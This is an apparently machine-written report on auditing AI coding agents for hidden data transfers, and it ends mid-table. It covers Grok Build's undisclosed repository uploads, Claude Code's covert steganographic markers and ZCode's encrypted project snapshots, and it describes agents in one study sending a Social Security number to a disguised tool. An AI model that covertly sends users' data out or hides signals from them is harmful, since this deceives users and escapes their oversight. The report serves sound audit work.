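# Independent security audits of AI coding agents: who should review what they do with data, and how to commission the review

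## What a coding agent sends out and what a review must establish

An AI coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to read, write and run code on a developer's behalf. The developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why the login page crashes", and the agent opens files, makes changes, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Antigravity from Google and Grok Build from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, then SpaceXAI). Each has a client that runs on the developer's machine and servers that the vendor operates. The AI model normally runs on those servers.

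In an independent security audit of a coding agent, someone outside the vendor examines the agent against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. These audits became pressing in 2026, when outside developers found several agents sending out data in ways that users did not know about. Two vendors responded with open code, outside reviewers and rewards for reported flaws. The findings concerned the vendors' own data behaviour, meaning what an agent and its vendor collect, send, store, use and delete. Reviewing that behaviour is different from testing whether an attacker could break in, and it starts with knowing what data leaves the user's machine in normal use.

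### How data leaves the machine

When a developer types a prompt, the client bundles it with standing instructions and the contents of any files it has opened, and sends the bundle to the model as a model request. The model returns either an answer or an instruction to open another file or run a command. The client carries out the instruction, adds the result to the bundle and sends the next request. One task can take dozens of requests.

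A coding agent has to send some code off the developer's machine because the model can only work on text that reaches it. Gergely, in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, points out that every agent sends its context window (the text the model has in front of it) to the server that runs the model. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that even when users supply their own key from a model provider, requests still pass through Cursor's servers, where the company assembles the final prompt. The exception is a developer who runs a model on their own hardware. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recorded that SpaceXSI advertised this option when it published Grok Build's code.

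A coding agent can also send data out through the commands it runs. OpenAI describes two controls on the commands that Codex runs. A sandbox limits where a command can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user first. A permitted command can still send data out. According to Clubic's *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, Claude Code put users' email addresses into web requests that it wrote itself, sending them to outside sites.

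Clients also send data about how they are used. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Data usage*, Claude Code by default sends performance and usage metrics to Anthropic and error reports to Sentry, an outside error-logging service. Anthropic states that the metrics contain no code or file paths. Codex has a similar default, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the fields. For example, a metric can record that Codex called its command-line tool and whether the call succeeded, without including the command itself. Small reports like these can still identify people. In November 2026, developers auditing T3 Code, an open-source control panel for coding agents, found that it took account identifiers from Claude Code's and Codex's files and turned each into a fixed label. The label made the same person recognisable on every machine they used, as Xataka's *El revuelo con T3 Code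 y programar con IA, explicado* explains.

Finally, an installed client also receives remote settings from the vendor's servers, which can change how it behaves without an update. SpaceXSI used one to stop Grok Build's uploads without changing the program on users' machines. A test result therefore holds for a given version under that day's settings, and a reviewer has to record both.

### Model requests, background uploads and indexing

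A background upload is data that the client sends to the vendor separately from model requests, whether or not the task needs it. Zargarov's *Vibe Coding VS Code Extension Monitors All Developer Activity* describes CodeAudit AI, an add-on for the code editor VS Code that offered AI review on request. The add-on also watched every edit and uploaded code that the developer pasted, over an unencrypted connection, even when nobody had asked for a review. Grok Build's upload was evident from its size. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* reports that in one test, Grok Build sent about 192 kilobytes in model requests and 5.1 gigabytes through a separate storage channel.

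Bulk transfer is not always improper. Cursor offers to index a codebase so that the agent can find relevant passages quickly, and the steps, as Cursor and an excerpt from Willison (2025) describe them, run like this:

1. The client uploads the code in small chunks.
2. Cursor's server turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meaning get similar numbers. It then discards the plain text.
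3. The server may keep the embeddings, along with file names and hashes (short fingerprints of the contents).
4. When the user asks a question, the server computes an embedding for it, looks for the nearest matches and returns their locations to the client.
5. The client reads those passages from the local disk and sends them up so that the model can answer.

Accounts of this process differ on whether plain code leaves the user's machine, which matters to a reviewer. Gergely says the embeddings are made on the user's machine, so only numbers are sent. According to Cursor's own page, the plain code is sent to the server and ceases to exist after the request. Cursor's account is probably the one to believe, since it is less flattering to the company. Stored embeddings are not obviously harmless either. They reminded Willison of a paper titled *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*.

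Disclosed indexing and an undisclosed upload can look very similar in network traffic, since both send files that the current task never touched. They differ in whether the vendor described the transfer beforehand, whether the user could refuse it, and whether refusing worked. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to compare the traffic with the documentation and the settings screen as they stood on the day of the test.

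### The five questions

A review of data behaviour can answer up to five questions:

1. What did the agent send?
2. What did the vendor store?
3. Who could read it?
4. What did the vendor use it for?
5. Did the vendor delete it?

An invented example shows that answering one question does little to answer the next. In January a developer types a database password into a settings file. In February she deletes the line, but her repository (the project's files and the recorded history of their changes) keeps the old version, so the password is still in the history. In June she asks a coding agent to correct a spelling mistake on a web page.

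The model requests contain only the web page, so a reviewer who looked only at them would report that no password was sent. But if the client also uploaded the whole repository in the background, the password was sent too. The vendor may or may not have stored it, since the server might build an index in memory and discard the rest, or write everything to disk and keep it for a year. If the stored file is encrypted, only people with access to the key can read it, but when the vendor holds the key, that can include the vendor's staff. Perhaps no one ever opened the file, or perhaps an engineer used it to track down a bug while the vendor respected her "do not train" setting. If the vendor later deletes the file, a backup or a derived index may survive. She should change the password whatever the review finds, which was also the advice in Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads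 sensitive information* after the Grok Build uploads.

An outsider with a laptop can establish much of what the client sends, but answering the other four questions mostly requires access to the vendor's servers, records and staff. After SpaceXSI promised to delete the Grok Build data, Axios listed what remained unclear: how long the company had stored it, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could check the deletion themselves.

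### What privacy settings change

Transmission, retention and training are separate, and most privacy settings govern only retention or training. Switching off "Improve the model" in Grok Build did not stop the upload. ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Zhipu, had separate settings for training and for indexing on the server, but neither stopped the client from packing and uploading projects, according to 林 and 郑 in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

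Zero data retention can be misread in the same way. It is a vendor's promise not to keep customer data after processing it, but the data is still sent to the vendor. Vendors sell it mainly to organisations. SpaceXSI's *Security* advises most customers against it because features that rely on stored data stop working. The promise also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting, according to a footnote in *Our commitment to zero data retention*. Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping user data for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, although several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements.

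Training settings also have gaps. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may use consumer sessions flagged for safety review, including to train safety models, regardless of the user's training setting. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions a separate Codex control for training on full environments, which the ordinary ChatGPT opt-out does not affect. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest" from training. It explains that it chose this wording because Copilot processes private code during use, and that code can be used for training unless the user opts out.

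The table gives the documented position on training. GitHub announced its current rule on 25 March in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The Codex row draws on OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. The table includes Antigravity because Google stopped serving its older tool, Gemini CLI, to consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 and pointed those users to Antigravity, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. The Antigravity row is based on a third-party site's copy of Google's additional terms.

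| Agent | Does the vendor train on individual users' code? | Business customers | Vendor's page, as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Only if the user's model-improvement setting is on | No, unless the customer opts in | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Codex | It may on Plus and Pro plans, unless the user opts out | No by default; API customers can opt in | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Cursor | It may when Privacy Mode is off; not when it is on | No separate rule given | Cursor, June 2026 |
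| GitHub Copilot | It may since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | No, without customer authorisation | GitHub, June 2026 |
| Grok Build | Depends on a consent screen and a privacy setting | API: only with explicit permission | SpaceXSI, 10 October 2026 |
| Antigravity | It may, unless the user changes a setting | Separate terms | Google, undated |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Cursor describes Privacy Mode on and off but does not state which setting new accounts start with, though Arize classed Cursor in July 2026 as training by default. SpaceXSI said that it had switched off default retention for every Grok Build user from 12 July 2026, but it does not specify on its October page which answer on the consent screen is preselected. An Antigravity user posting as Allen2030 (2026) complained in *Urgent* that the only switch available was "Enable Telemetry". A reply on Google's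 forum confirmed that this switch stops the collection of interactions, and the thread then turned to whether that wording covers training.

The training choice can also affect how long a vendor keeps data. Anthropic keeps consumer users' Claude Code data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they do not. In every row of the table, the agent still sends code to the model.

### When the vendor is the subject

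Most security guidance for coding agents assumes that the agent needs restraining and that the vendor will supply the restraints. In an article on running Codex safely, OpenAI (2026) lists what security teams need to govern: what agents can access, when a human must approve their actions, which systems they can interact with, and what telemetry explains their behaviour. This approach makes sense against a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, or an agent that deletes the wrong folder. It also reflects the fact that vendors often write the guidance, and an old habit among software buyers, who decide whether to trust the maker before installation and afterwards worry about everyone else.

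Those controls do little about an upload that the vendor built in. 林 and 郑 observe that the upload components in ZCode and Grok Build ran outside the agent's tool-calling loop, so no approval prompt covered them. Sandboxing the agent's commands also does not restrict the client's own connection to the vendor.

When a review examines the vendor's conduct, the reviewer has to test the claims in the vendor's documentation. The vendor also holds most of the evidence and can change the client's behaviour through remote settings during the review. The reviewer has to plan for this even if the vendor is honest, because a conclusion that relies on the vendor's word is no better supported than the vendor's own claims.

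林 and 郑 go further and argue that no rule in the security frameworks built for agents constrains the vendors themselves. This seems roughly right about the focus of those frameworks, but it would be wrong about the law, because data protection law is mainly about vendor conduct. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs, to tell people what it collects and why, to keep the data no longer than necessary, and in many circumstances to erase it on request. Regulators can audit companies and fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 28, a vendor that handles personal data on a business customer's behalf must follow the customer's documented instructions and submit to audits by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Anyone commissioning a review from the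 customer's side should look for that clause first. China's Personal Information Protection Law also limits collection to what is necessary and requires companies to audit their own compliance regularly.

Data protection law does leave gaps. It covers only personal data, so customers must rely on contract and trade secret law to protect much of their source code, such as secret algorithms. Repository histories are a partial exception, since they usually record the name and email address of everyone who made a change. 林 and 郑 also complain that no regulation makes vendors record what leaves a user's computer. This complaint is better founded, because the GDPR requires companies to record what kinds of data they process and why, but not to log each transfer. Rules also don't guarantee that anyone checks compliance. Individual developers, not regulators, brought the 2026 cases to light.

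People use the word "audit" loosely for several kinds of checking:

- An audit examines a product or a company against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion.
- A penetration test is a time-limited attempt to break into a system, and its report lists the weaknesses the testers found.
- A certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a published standard.
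- Informal research is an investigation that someone undertakes on their own initiative, without a contract or agreed criteria.

A coding agent that uploads whole repositories to its vendor can pass a penetration test, because the test checks whether outsiders can break in. An audit will also miss the upload if its criteria cover only defences against outsiders, so whoever commissions the audit has to include the vendor's own handling of data in the criteria.

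## Testing what leaves the developer's machine

Anyone can find out what a coding agent sends by intercepting its traffic on a computer they control. The vendor does not have to cooperate, and the tools are free. The steps run in this order:

1. Record the client's exact version and the hash of its program file.
2. Plant canaries (unique made-up strings) in the files of a throwaway repository.
3. Capture and decrypt everything that the machine sends.
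4. Give the agent a control task that needs no files.
5. Repeat the run with each privacy setting changed.
6. Inspect the program for behaviour that the runs did not trigger.
7. Have someone else repeat the test on another machine.

The study that exposed Grok Build's uploads in July 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), followed most of these steps. The pseudonymous cereblab published the commands, an inventory of the captured files and a list of what the study did not prove. The write-up also acknowledges some mistakes, which are as useful to a reviewer as the findings.

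### Setting up the capture

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac, signed in with an ordinary consumer account. The write-up gives the program file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from every byte, so anyone whose copy has the same hash has the same program. A reviewer should also keep a copy of the file and turn off automatic updates. Vendors replace old versions quickly, and a finding about a program that no one can obtain is hard to check.

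Canaries let the tester trace captured data back to the file it came from. cereblab gave each file its own marker and put a fake API key and a fake database password in a `.env` file, where developers often keep real ones. The fake keys did not have the format of real keys, so Grok Build might still have had a filter for those. cereblab also did not test a file that Git, the program that records a repository's history, was set to ignore. A reviewer can easily cover both cases, and can also commit a canary and then delete it to see whether the history leaves the machine.

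Clients encrypt their traffic, so a plain recording shows only where data went and how much was sent. To read the contents, cereblab used mitmproxy, a free program that sits between the client and the internet, decrypts each request, saves a copy and passes it on. This works only if the client accepts mitmproxy's certificate in place of the vendor's. cereblab configured the Mac to trust that certificate and set an environment variable that routed Grok Build through the proxy.

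Some programs accept only the vendor's own certificate, which is called certificate pinning. Grok Build did not do this, and a copy of its documentation, *Enterprise Deployments*, explains how to install the certificate of a proxy that inspects traffic. If a program does pin certificates, the reviewer has to modify it or get a special build from the vendor.

The capture also has to cover the whole machine. cereblab first used a tool that counts the traffic of one process at a time, saw less than 1 MB, and concluded that the large uploads had failed and that Grok Build had deleted the files locally. It later withdrew this conclusion because a separate process had done the uploading, and some of the data could go straight to Google's servers, bypassing the monitored address. It also retracted an inference from the client's upload queue, because the queue empties whether an upload succeeds or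 fails.

### What the control task showed

When a tester asks an agent to fix code, the agent has a reason to open files, so it is hard to tell necessary transfers from unnecessary ones. A control task avoids this problem because it doesn't require any files. For example, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to read any files.

In one such run, the canary from an unopened file did not appear in any model request. But Grok Build was also sending compressed uploads to a storage address, and cereblab could not unpack the one that might have held the file. A tester who checked only the model requests would have missed these uploads and reported that Grok Build sent only the files it read.

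Measuring the uploads gave a partial answer. cereblab filled a repository with 12 GB of random data, which does not compress, so the volume sent roughly matches the volume on disk. Five model requests carried 196,705 bytes, or about 192 KB. The background uploads carried 5.10 GiB, mostly in chunks of about 75 MB. The ratio is near 27,800. (Axios put it at about 26,000, probably by dividing the rounded figures.)

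cereblab did not log the prompt for this session, but that hardly matters, since 192 KB cannot hold 5 GiB of files. The capture ended while uploads were still running, so 5.10 GiB is a minimum and nobody knows from this run whether all 12 GB would have gone. The uploads also continued after the free account reached its usage limit and the server began refusing model requests. They were evidently not helping the model to answer.

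The volume of data sent does not show what the data contains. The best evidence of the contents came from a real project in which cereblab planted a canary and again told the agent to open nothing. Grok Build uploaded a 152 KB Git bundle, a single file that packs a repository together with its history. cereblab unpacked it with an ordinary Git command and found the canary word for word, along with all four commits. The same test on an unrelated repository gave the same result.

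The bundle held 47 files, although cereblab elsewhere describes this project as having 298. The gap may be because Git bundles contain only committed material, so "the whole repository" probably means everything committed to it, not everything in the folder. Grok Build may have collected more in other cases. Willison repeats one user's account of running it in a home directory and seeing it upload SSH keys, a password database and photos, but that account is not a published capture.

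Grok Build also sent the contents of the files it read, without removing secrets. The fake password appeared in full in a model request and in a session archive that the client prepared for storage. The task required the model request but not the archive.

### Changing settings and repeating the test

cereblab ran the Git bundle test with "Improve the model" switched off. The repository went up anyway, and the server's settings reply still contained the entry `trace_upload_enabled: true`. This was not a matched comparison, because the 12 GB run with the switch on used a different repository and a free account, while the bundle run used a paid one. It didn't need to be. A single upload with the switch off is enough to prove that the switch does not prevent uploads.

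A developer called wetlink found that proving a setting works is harder. On 13 July, wetlink commented on cereblab's page, reporting the same program hash on a second Mac and 339 upload entries in the client's own log. The entries covered four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. They record archives that the client had queued, so they support cereblab's account of the mechanism but are weaker evidence of transfer than a network capture.

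wetlink then tested the local switches and announced that two entries in the configuration file had no effect. A correction followed the same day. Environment variables left over from an earlier test had been overriding the file, and in a clean environment both entries worked. A reviewer should therefore start every run from a clean state and change one setting at a time. wetlink's revised test script also treats "no upload observed" as a failure to reach a result, which is a sensible precaution, since an upload can be absent because the test broke.

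Comparisons between products need the same care. According to The Hacker News, cereblab found that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut off its realistic task, so its result is weaker.

### What the study left open

cereblab did not prove that the company trained on the code, and did not try every combination of account and setting. The finding that the upload was undocumented rests on the install script and quickstart pages, not on all of the company's documentation. Of the four repository sizes that cereblab tried, only the 12 GB run has a surviving log.

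cereblab counts storage among the proven facts. The capture proves that the server accepted the data, while the evidence for storage is less direct: the program and its upload records name a Google Cloud storage bucket as the destination. Grok Build's vendor, called SpaceXAI at the time, has since removed most of the doubt. As CyberInsider reports, the company acknowledged that it had retained coding data by default during the early beta, though it published no advisory that specified what it had uploaded or how many users it had affected.

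Even the publication date is uncertain. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, quoting The Register, gives Sunday 12 July, and Axios wrote that the report came out over the weekend. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) gives Friday 10 July, and AInauten's *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* gives Monday. Sunday is the most likely, since it agrees with Axios and leaves time for wetlink's reply on the 13th. The date affects how one judges the vendor, because SpaceXAI says it turned off default retention on 12 July. The company therefore took two days to respond if the report came out on Friday, responded within hours if it came out on Sunday, or had already begun if it came out on Monday. A reviewer can prevent this kind of dispute by storing a dated copy of the findings where neither side can alter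 it.

### Cantina's analysis and the dispute over opt-outs

The security company Cantina separately examined Grok Build by reverse-engineering it, or working out what the program does without its source code. Cantina's *Every agent will have a grok build moment* describes a session with all of the agent's tools turned off, so that the model could not read files or run commands. A collector running in the background still uploaded the repository. This is a better control than cereblab's, because a model can fail to follow an instruction not to open files but cannot use a tool it doesn't have. Cantina also found that the upload included deleted files that remained in the repository's history.

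The two analyses conflict over users who had opted out. Cantina writes that SpaceXAI told it that the collection left out users on zero-retention or opt-out plans, and that this was consistent with its own observations. It does not describe the test behind those observations. cereblab captured an upload from an account with "Improve the model" off. They may be talking about different switches:

| Setting | Reported effect | Basis |
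|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" off | Repository upload continued | cereblab's capture |
| `/privacy` command | Changes retention but does not block sending | cereblab's test, reported by 14 July |
| `disable_codebase_upload` in the local configuration file | Blocked the repository upload, even with uploads forced on | wetlink's client logs |
| Zero-retention or opt-out plan | No collection | SpaceXAI's statement; Cantina says its observations agree |

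SpaceXAI stated publicly that users had always been able to disable uploads in the client and that it had respected their choice. That could be true of the local configuration entry even if switching off "Improve the model", the setting most developers would have tried, did not stop uploads. cereblab's test of `/privacy` doesn't settle the matter, because SpaceXAI refers to a choice that existed from launch and cereblab says the command was added after the study came out. The background uploads had also probably stopped by the time of the test.

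Outsiders can no longer recreate the conditions, because the company's servers now send different settings. SpaceXAI's storage records for accounts that had opted out before 12 July could resolve the dispute. Until then, cereblab's capture deserves more weight than Cantina's sentence about opt-outs, because that sentence relies partly on the vendor. Cantina's tone also changed. Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash* quotes the first post, by Cantina's chief executive, as describing a "malware-like" collector. In the later article, Cantina praises SpaceXAI's response and offers its own services to other firms that build agents.

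### Why a clean capture holds only for that day

On 13 July cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 client six more times and saw no storage uploads. According to The Hacker News, the server's settings reply now contained `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`. Another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the new flag on his account. The upload code was still present in version 0.2.99, so the company could have turned it back on without an update.

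Someone who tested Grok Build for the first time that day would have found nothing, and would have been right about that day. The same problem could arise with an honest vendor that is trying out a feature on some of its users, or with a dishonest one that recognises the reviewer's account. The precautions are fairly simple:

- Save the server's settings reply alongside every capture.
- Test from several accounts, including at least one that the vendor cannot connect with the review.
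- Repeat the captures later, on dates that the vendor does not know in advance.
- Find out which remote settings the client accepts, and force each one on to see what the program is capable of.

wetlink used the last of these to check the local block, by forcing uploads on through environment variables and confirming that the configuration entry still stopped them. In Grok Build, environment variables override the configuration file, and both override the remote setting, so a customer could keep uploads off whatever the server sent. There is a trap for administrators, though. *Enterprise Deployments* ranks the system-wide managed file below the user's own preferences, so a block placed there is only a default. An update could also change the order, which is a reason to rerun the test after each one.

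### Claude Code's hidden markers

A 5 GiB transfer is hard to overlook. For about three months Claude Code could send a signal that added at most two bytes to a model request. A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, exposed it, and OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026) dates the incident to 30 June 2026. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the relevant code from version 2.1.196. It works as follows:

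1. The client checks whether the user has redirected its requests from Anthropic to another address, such as a company gateway or a reseller. If not, it does nothing unusual.
2. If so, it checks whether the computer's time zone is Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the address is on a list of domains, and whether the address contains the name of a Chinese AI lab, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu".
3. It encodes the answers in the sentence of its standing instructions that gives the date. A Chinese time zone changes the hyphens in the date to slashes. The other two checks determine which of four nearly identical apostrophes appears in "Today's".

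Two date formats and four kinds of apostrophe give eight combinations, or three bits of information. The signal is part of the text meant for the model, so it would still reach Anthropic through a reseller's gateway that passed requests on unchanged.

The wire capture that exposed Grok Build would have missed these markers. They add too few bytes to stand out from the normal variation between requests, and a search for canaries finds nothing because the markers contain no file contents. They never appear with default settings, and routing the traffic through mitmproxy as cereblab did would not trigger them, since that method leaves the client's destination address unchanged. Reading the program was the practical way to find them, and Anthropic had made that harder by scrambling the lists so that a simple text search would not find them. A reviewer who knows about the markers can confirm them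 on the wire by sending the same prompt through a redirected address twice, changing only the time zone, and comparing the requests character by character.

The code proves what the client wrote into its requests, but not what Anthropic did with the information. Thereallo only assumes that Anthropic's servers read it.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the markers an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and would remove the code in the next day's release. The Decoder dates the first version with the check to 2 April, and that version's release notes did not mention the check. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls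 back China tracking code* (2026) reported that the removal was under way on 1 July. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed post-mortem.

The explanation is believable, since the lists consist largely of Chinese companies, AI labs and resellers. Thereallo accepts the purpose too, but objects that Anthropic could have sent an ordinary, documented field. Resellers could strip out an announced marker more easily, but Thereallo and LegitMichel777 both considered the hidden one easy to evade as well. Whatever the motive, a review of data behaviour would still find that the client sent information about users' machines without telling them. A reviewer can also check the promised removal by looking for the function in the next release.

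### What published source code adds

Inspecting a finished program is slow. cereblab listed the readable text inside Grok Build's program file and found the name of the storage bucket and of a module called `xai-data-collector`. A reviewer can use such names to decide where to look, but can't tell from them whether the code ever runs. With the source code, a reviewer can see the conditions under which it runs, including rare ones like a Chinese time zone.

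SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source on 15 July, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Willison counted 844,530 lines and searched them with help from Claude Code. He found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returns an error message that the upload is unavailable.

One limit of published source code is that it may not cover past versions. Cantina argues that publishing code settles debates that statements can't, and notes that the release includes the collector. But SpaceXAI released the code after it had stopped the uploads, as a single commit without its history, so nobody can use it to establish what version 0.2.93 did in early July. The evidence for that is still the old program file and the captures.

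Another limit is that the program on users' machines may not match the published code. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the introduction to the repository, says the company periodically copies the source from an internal repository and records the internal revision in a small file. Outsiders cannot open the internal repository, so they cannot compare the two. The company also distributes a ready-made program separately, and some evidence suggests it builds that program differently. Gergely quotes an engineer, Elliot Arledge, who got more than 190 errors when he tried to compile the published tests with Rust's standard build tool. Bazel, another build tool, tolerates errors of that kind. After he fixed them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

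A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a distributed program came from its published source. The vendor publishes the source along with exact build instructions, including the versions of the compiler and of every outside component. An outsider follows the instructions and compares the hash of the result with that of the distributed program. If the hashes match, the program came from that source. Getting a match takes some work, because compilers often insert the time, folder names or other details of the machine they ran on, and a single different byte changes the hash. Outsiders also have to remove the vendor's digital signature from the distributed program before the comparison, since they cannot produce it themselves. The Tor Browser and the Android version of the messaging app Signal both support this check.

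A match proves only that the program corresponds to the source. Someone still has to read the source, because harmful code can be reproduced as exactly as harmless code. If a vendor does not offer reproducible builds, a cautious customer can compile the client from source and use that copy instead of the vendor's, but has to repeat the work for every update.

The last limit is that client source code shows which remote settings the client responds to, but not which ones the server will send in the future or what happens to data after it reaches the server. Elon Musk acknowledged a version of this problem when he promised to publish the code of the social network X. According to Slashdot, he said he would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code was the code actually running. That promise would not by itself cover the servers behind Grok Build.

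### Automated checks against privacy policies

Comparing an agent's traffic with its vendor's privacy policy takes a long time by hand. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, describe a tool, AudAgent, that does it while the agent runs:

1. Four language models separately convert the privacy policy into a list of entries. Each entry gives a type of data, how the company collects it, why, whom it shares it with and how long it keeps it. AudAgent retains the types of data that at least three models found.
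2. AudAgent reads the traffic between the agent, known model providers and outside tools. A Microsoft program called Presidio picks out personal data such as names and email addresses.
3. AudAgent labels each item according to whether the user supplied it directly, whether the task uses it, which outside tool receives it and how much time has passed since the agent collected it.
4. It compares the labels with the policy entry for that type of data. If they don't match, it warns the user and can block the transfer.

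The vote is meant to make up for individual models' mistakes. Suppose that each of *M* models judges an entry correctly with probability *α*, independently of the others, and that before the vote the entry is as likely to be right as wrong. If *m* models vote for it, the probability that it belongs in the list is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*) / *α*)^(2*m* − *M*)).

With *α* = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this gives about 0.94. The true figure is probably lower, because language models are trained on similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges that its assumption of independence is an idealisation.

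Detecting personal data proved harder than reading policies. On 100 prompts from one test set, AudAgent found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of what it flagged was correct. On 100 samples from a harder set, the figures were 52% and 64%. AudAgent can therefore catch violations, but the absence of a flag is poor evidence of compliance. It added a small delay of 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task according to the paper's table, although the text gives 0.29 as the lower end.

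AudAgent is most useful against an agent that passes data to the wrong outside service. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues disguised a web search tool as a tool for saving files and asked four agents to save a US Social Security number with it. The agents running on Claude and Gemini complied, the one running on DeepSeek asked for confirmation first, and the one on GPT-4o refused. When given a rule against sharing such numbers, AudAgent detected and blocked the transfer for all four.

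It is much less suited to reviewing a vendor. Its design assumes that the model provider follows the agreed protocol and receives only what the agent sends it. To catch Grok Build's uploads, it would have had to watch the storage address and unpack a Git bundle. Even then, Presidio would have searched the code for personal data, not trade secrets. It measures retention as the time between an item's collection and its later reuse on the user's machine, which doesn't show how long the vendor keeps a copy.

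The policies themselves are a further weakness. When AudAgent processed OpenAI's policy, it reduced six purposes for using data to two, "relevant" and "irrelevant", and turned the retention terms into an unlimited period, which no observation could violate. Vague policies cause the same problem for human reviewers. cereblab noted that xAI's consumer policy already disclosed, in broad terms, that the company used data to improve its models, so even a flawless comparison with the policy might have passed the Grok Build upload. AudAgent also accepts rules that users write in ordinary language, and a commissioner's own criteria would be a stricter test than most privacy policies.

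## Testing what the vendor stores and deletes

A wire capture ends when the server confirms it has received the data. The vendor may then keep the file for a year, copy it to a second data centre or delete it within a minute, and the traffic on the developer's machine looks the same in every case. Asking the vendor's server whether a file still exists helps only a little, because the vendor controls the answer.

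Deletion is harder to prove than storage. One surviving copy proves that a company stored something, but proving that it deleted everything would require searching every disk, backup and laptop in the company, which nobody can do. A reviewer can only collect records from several systems, check that they agree, and report where they searched.

### The records a reviewer needs

Nearly all the evidence on storage, use and deletion is in the vendor's hands:

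- A storage inventory lists every place the data could have gone: buckets (named containers for files in a cloud service), databases, search indexes, log systems and outside suppliers. The reviewer should compare the vendor's list with the cloud provider's bills, because a forgotten bucket still costs money every month.
- Access logs record which person or program read a file, and when. Cloud services often leave detailed read logs off until the customer turns them on, so a vendor may have none for the period that matters.
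- Deletion records give the time of each deletion and the account that carried it out.
- Backup policies determine how long copies outlive the original. The reviewer also has to check for versioning, a storage option that keeps the old version of a file after someone deletes it.
- Key custody records identify who could decrypt the files, and whether anyone used, exported or destroyed the key.
- Training data records list the datasets that went into each model and where they came from. The reviewer looks for any job that read from the place where the uploads were stored.
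- Staff interviews can bring out what the records miss, such as an engineer who copied a customer's archive to a laptop to reproduce a bug.

These records are most useful together. For example, a reviewer would need both the logs and the interviews to discover that a program called "eval-loader" read 3,000 customer archives in May and that no engineer can explain what it was for.

### The package on ferstar's disk

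The September 2026 dispute over ZCode, whose vendor is Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is a good test of how much of this evidence reaches the public. It began when a developer freeing up disk space found that ZCode's data folder had grown to more than 700 MB. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) traced much of this to a single encrypted file of 313 MB. A small status file next to it gave the path of a commercial project, described the encrypted file as a full snapshot and recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it.

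ferstar could not open the package, but ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the contents of a snapshot, with 42,411 files on it. By unpacking the client's code, ferstar then worked out how the upload was meant to run:

1. The client asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replies with a snapshot number, a size limit, temporary credentials for Alibaba Cloud's storage service and an encryption key.
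2. The client packs the project into a compressed archive and encrypts it.
3. The client sends the archive straight to Alibaba's storage, bypassing Z.ai's own application servers.
4. Alibaba's storage service notifies Z.ai's server that the archive has arrived.

ferstar's package was stuck at the third step. It proves what ZCode collected and kept trying to send, but not that Z.ai received this particular archive. ferstar also saw the running program holding open connections to two Alibaba storage nodes, which fits the account without proving a transfer.

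林 and 郑 report that another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated ferstar's investigation on his own Mac. He checked the snapshot records for four projects and found a marker in at least one showing that the server had accepted the upload. According to the client's code, ZCode writes this marker only after the server confirms receipt. This is the best public evidence of a completed upload, especially since the company Chengming Technology withdrew its claim that six of its projects had been uploaded. But it covers only one machine, and it proves that the server received the data, not that Z.ai kept it. Z.ai has conceded that uploads could happen, so the open questions are how many there were, what they contained and how long Z.ai kept them.

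The most quoted figure from the case is that 86.6% of the package was project history. The breakdown in DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) gives a slightly different picture:

| Part of the snapshot | Share of its size |
|---|---|
| Cached large files, such as images and other binary assets | 56.8% |
| The recorded history of changes | 29.6% |
| Logs of local Git operations | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | 13.4% |

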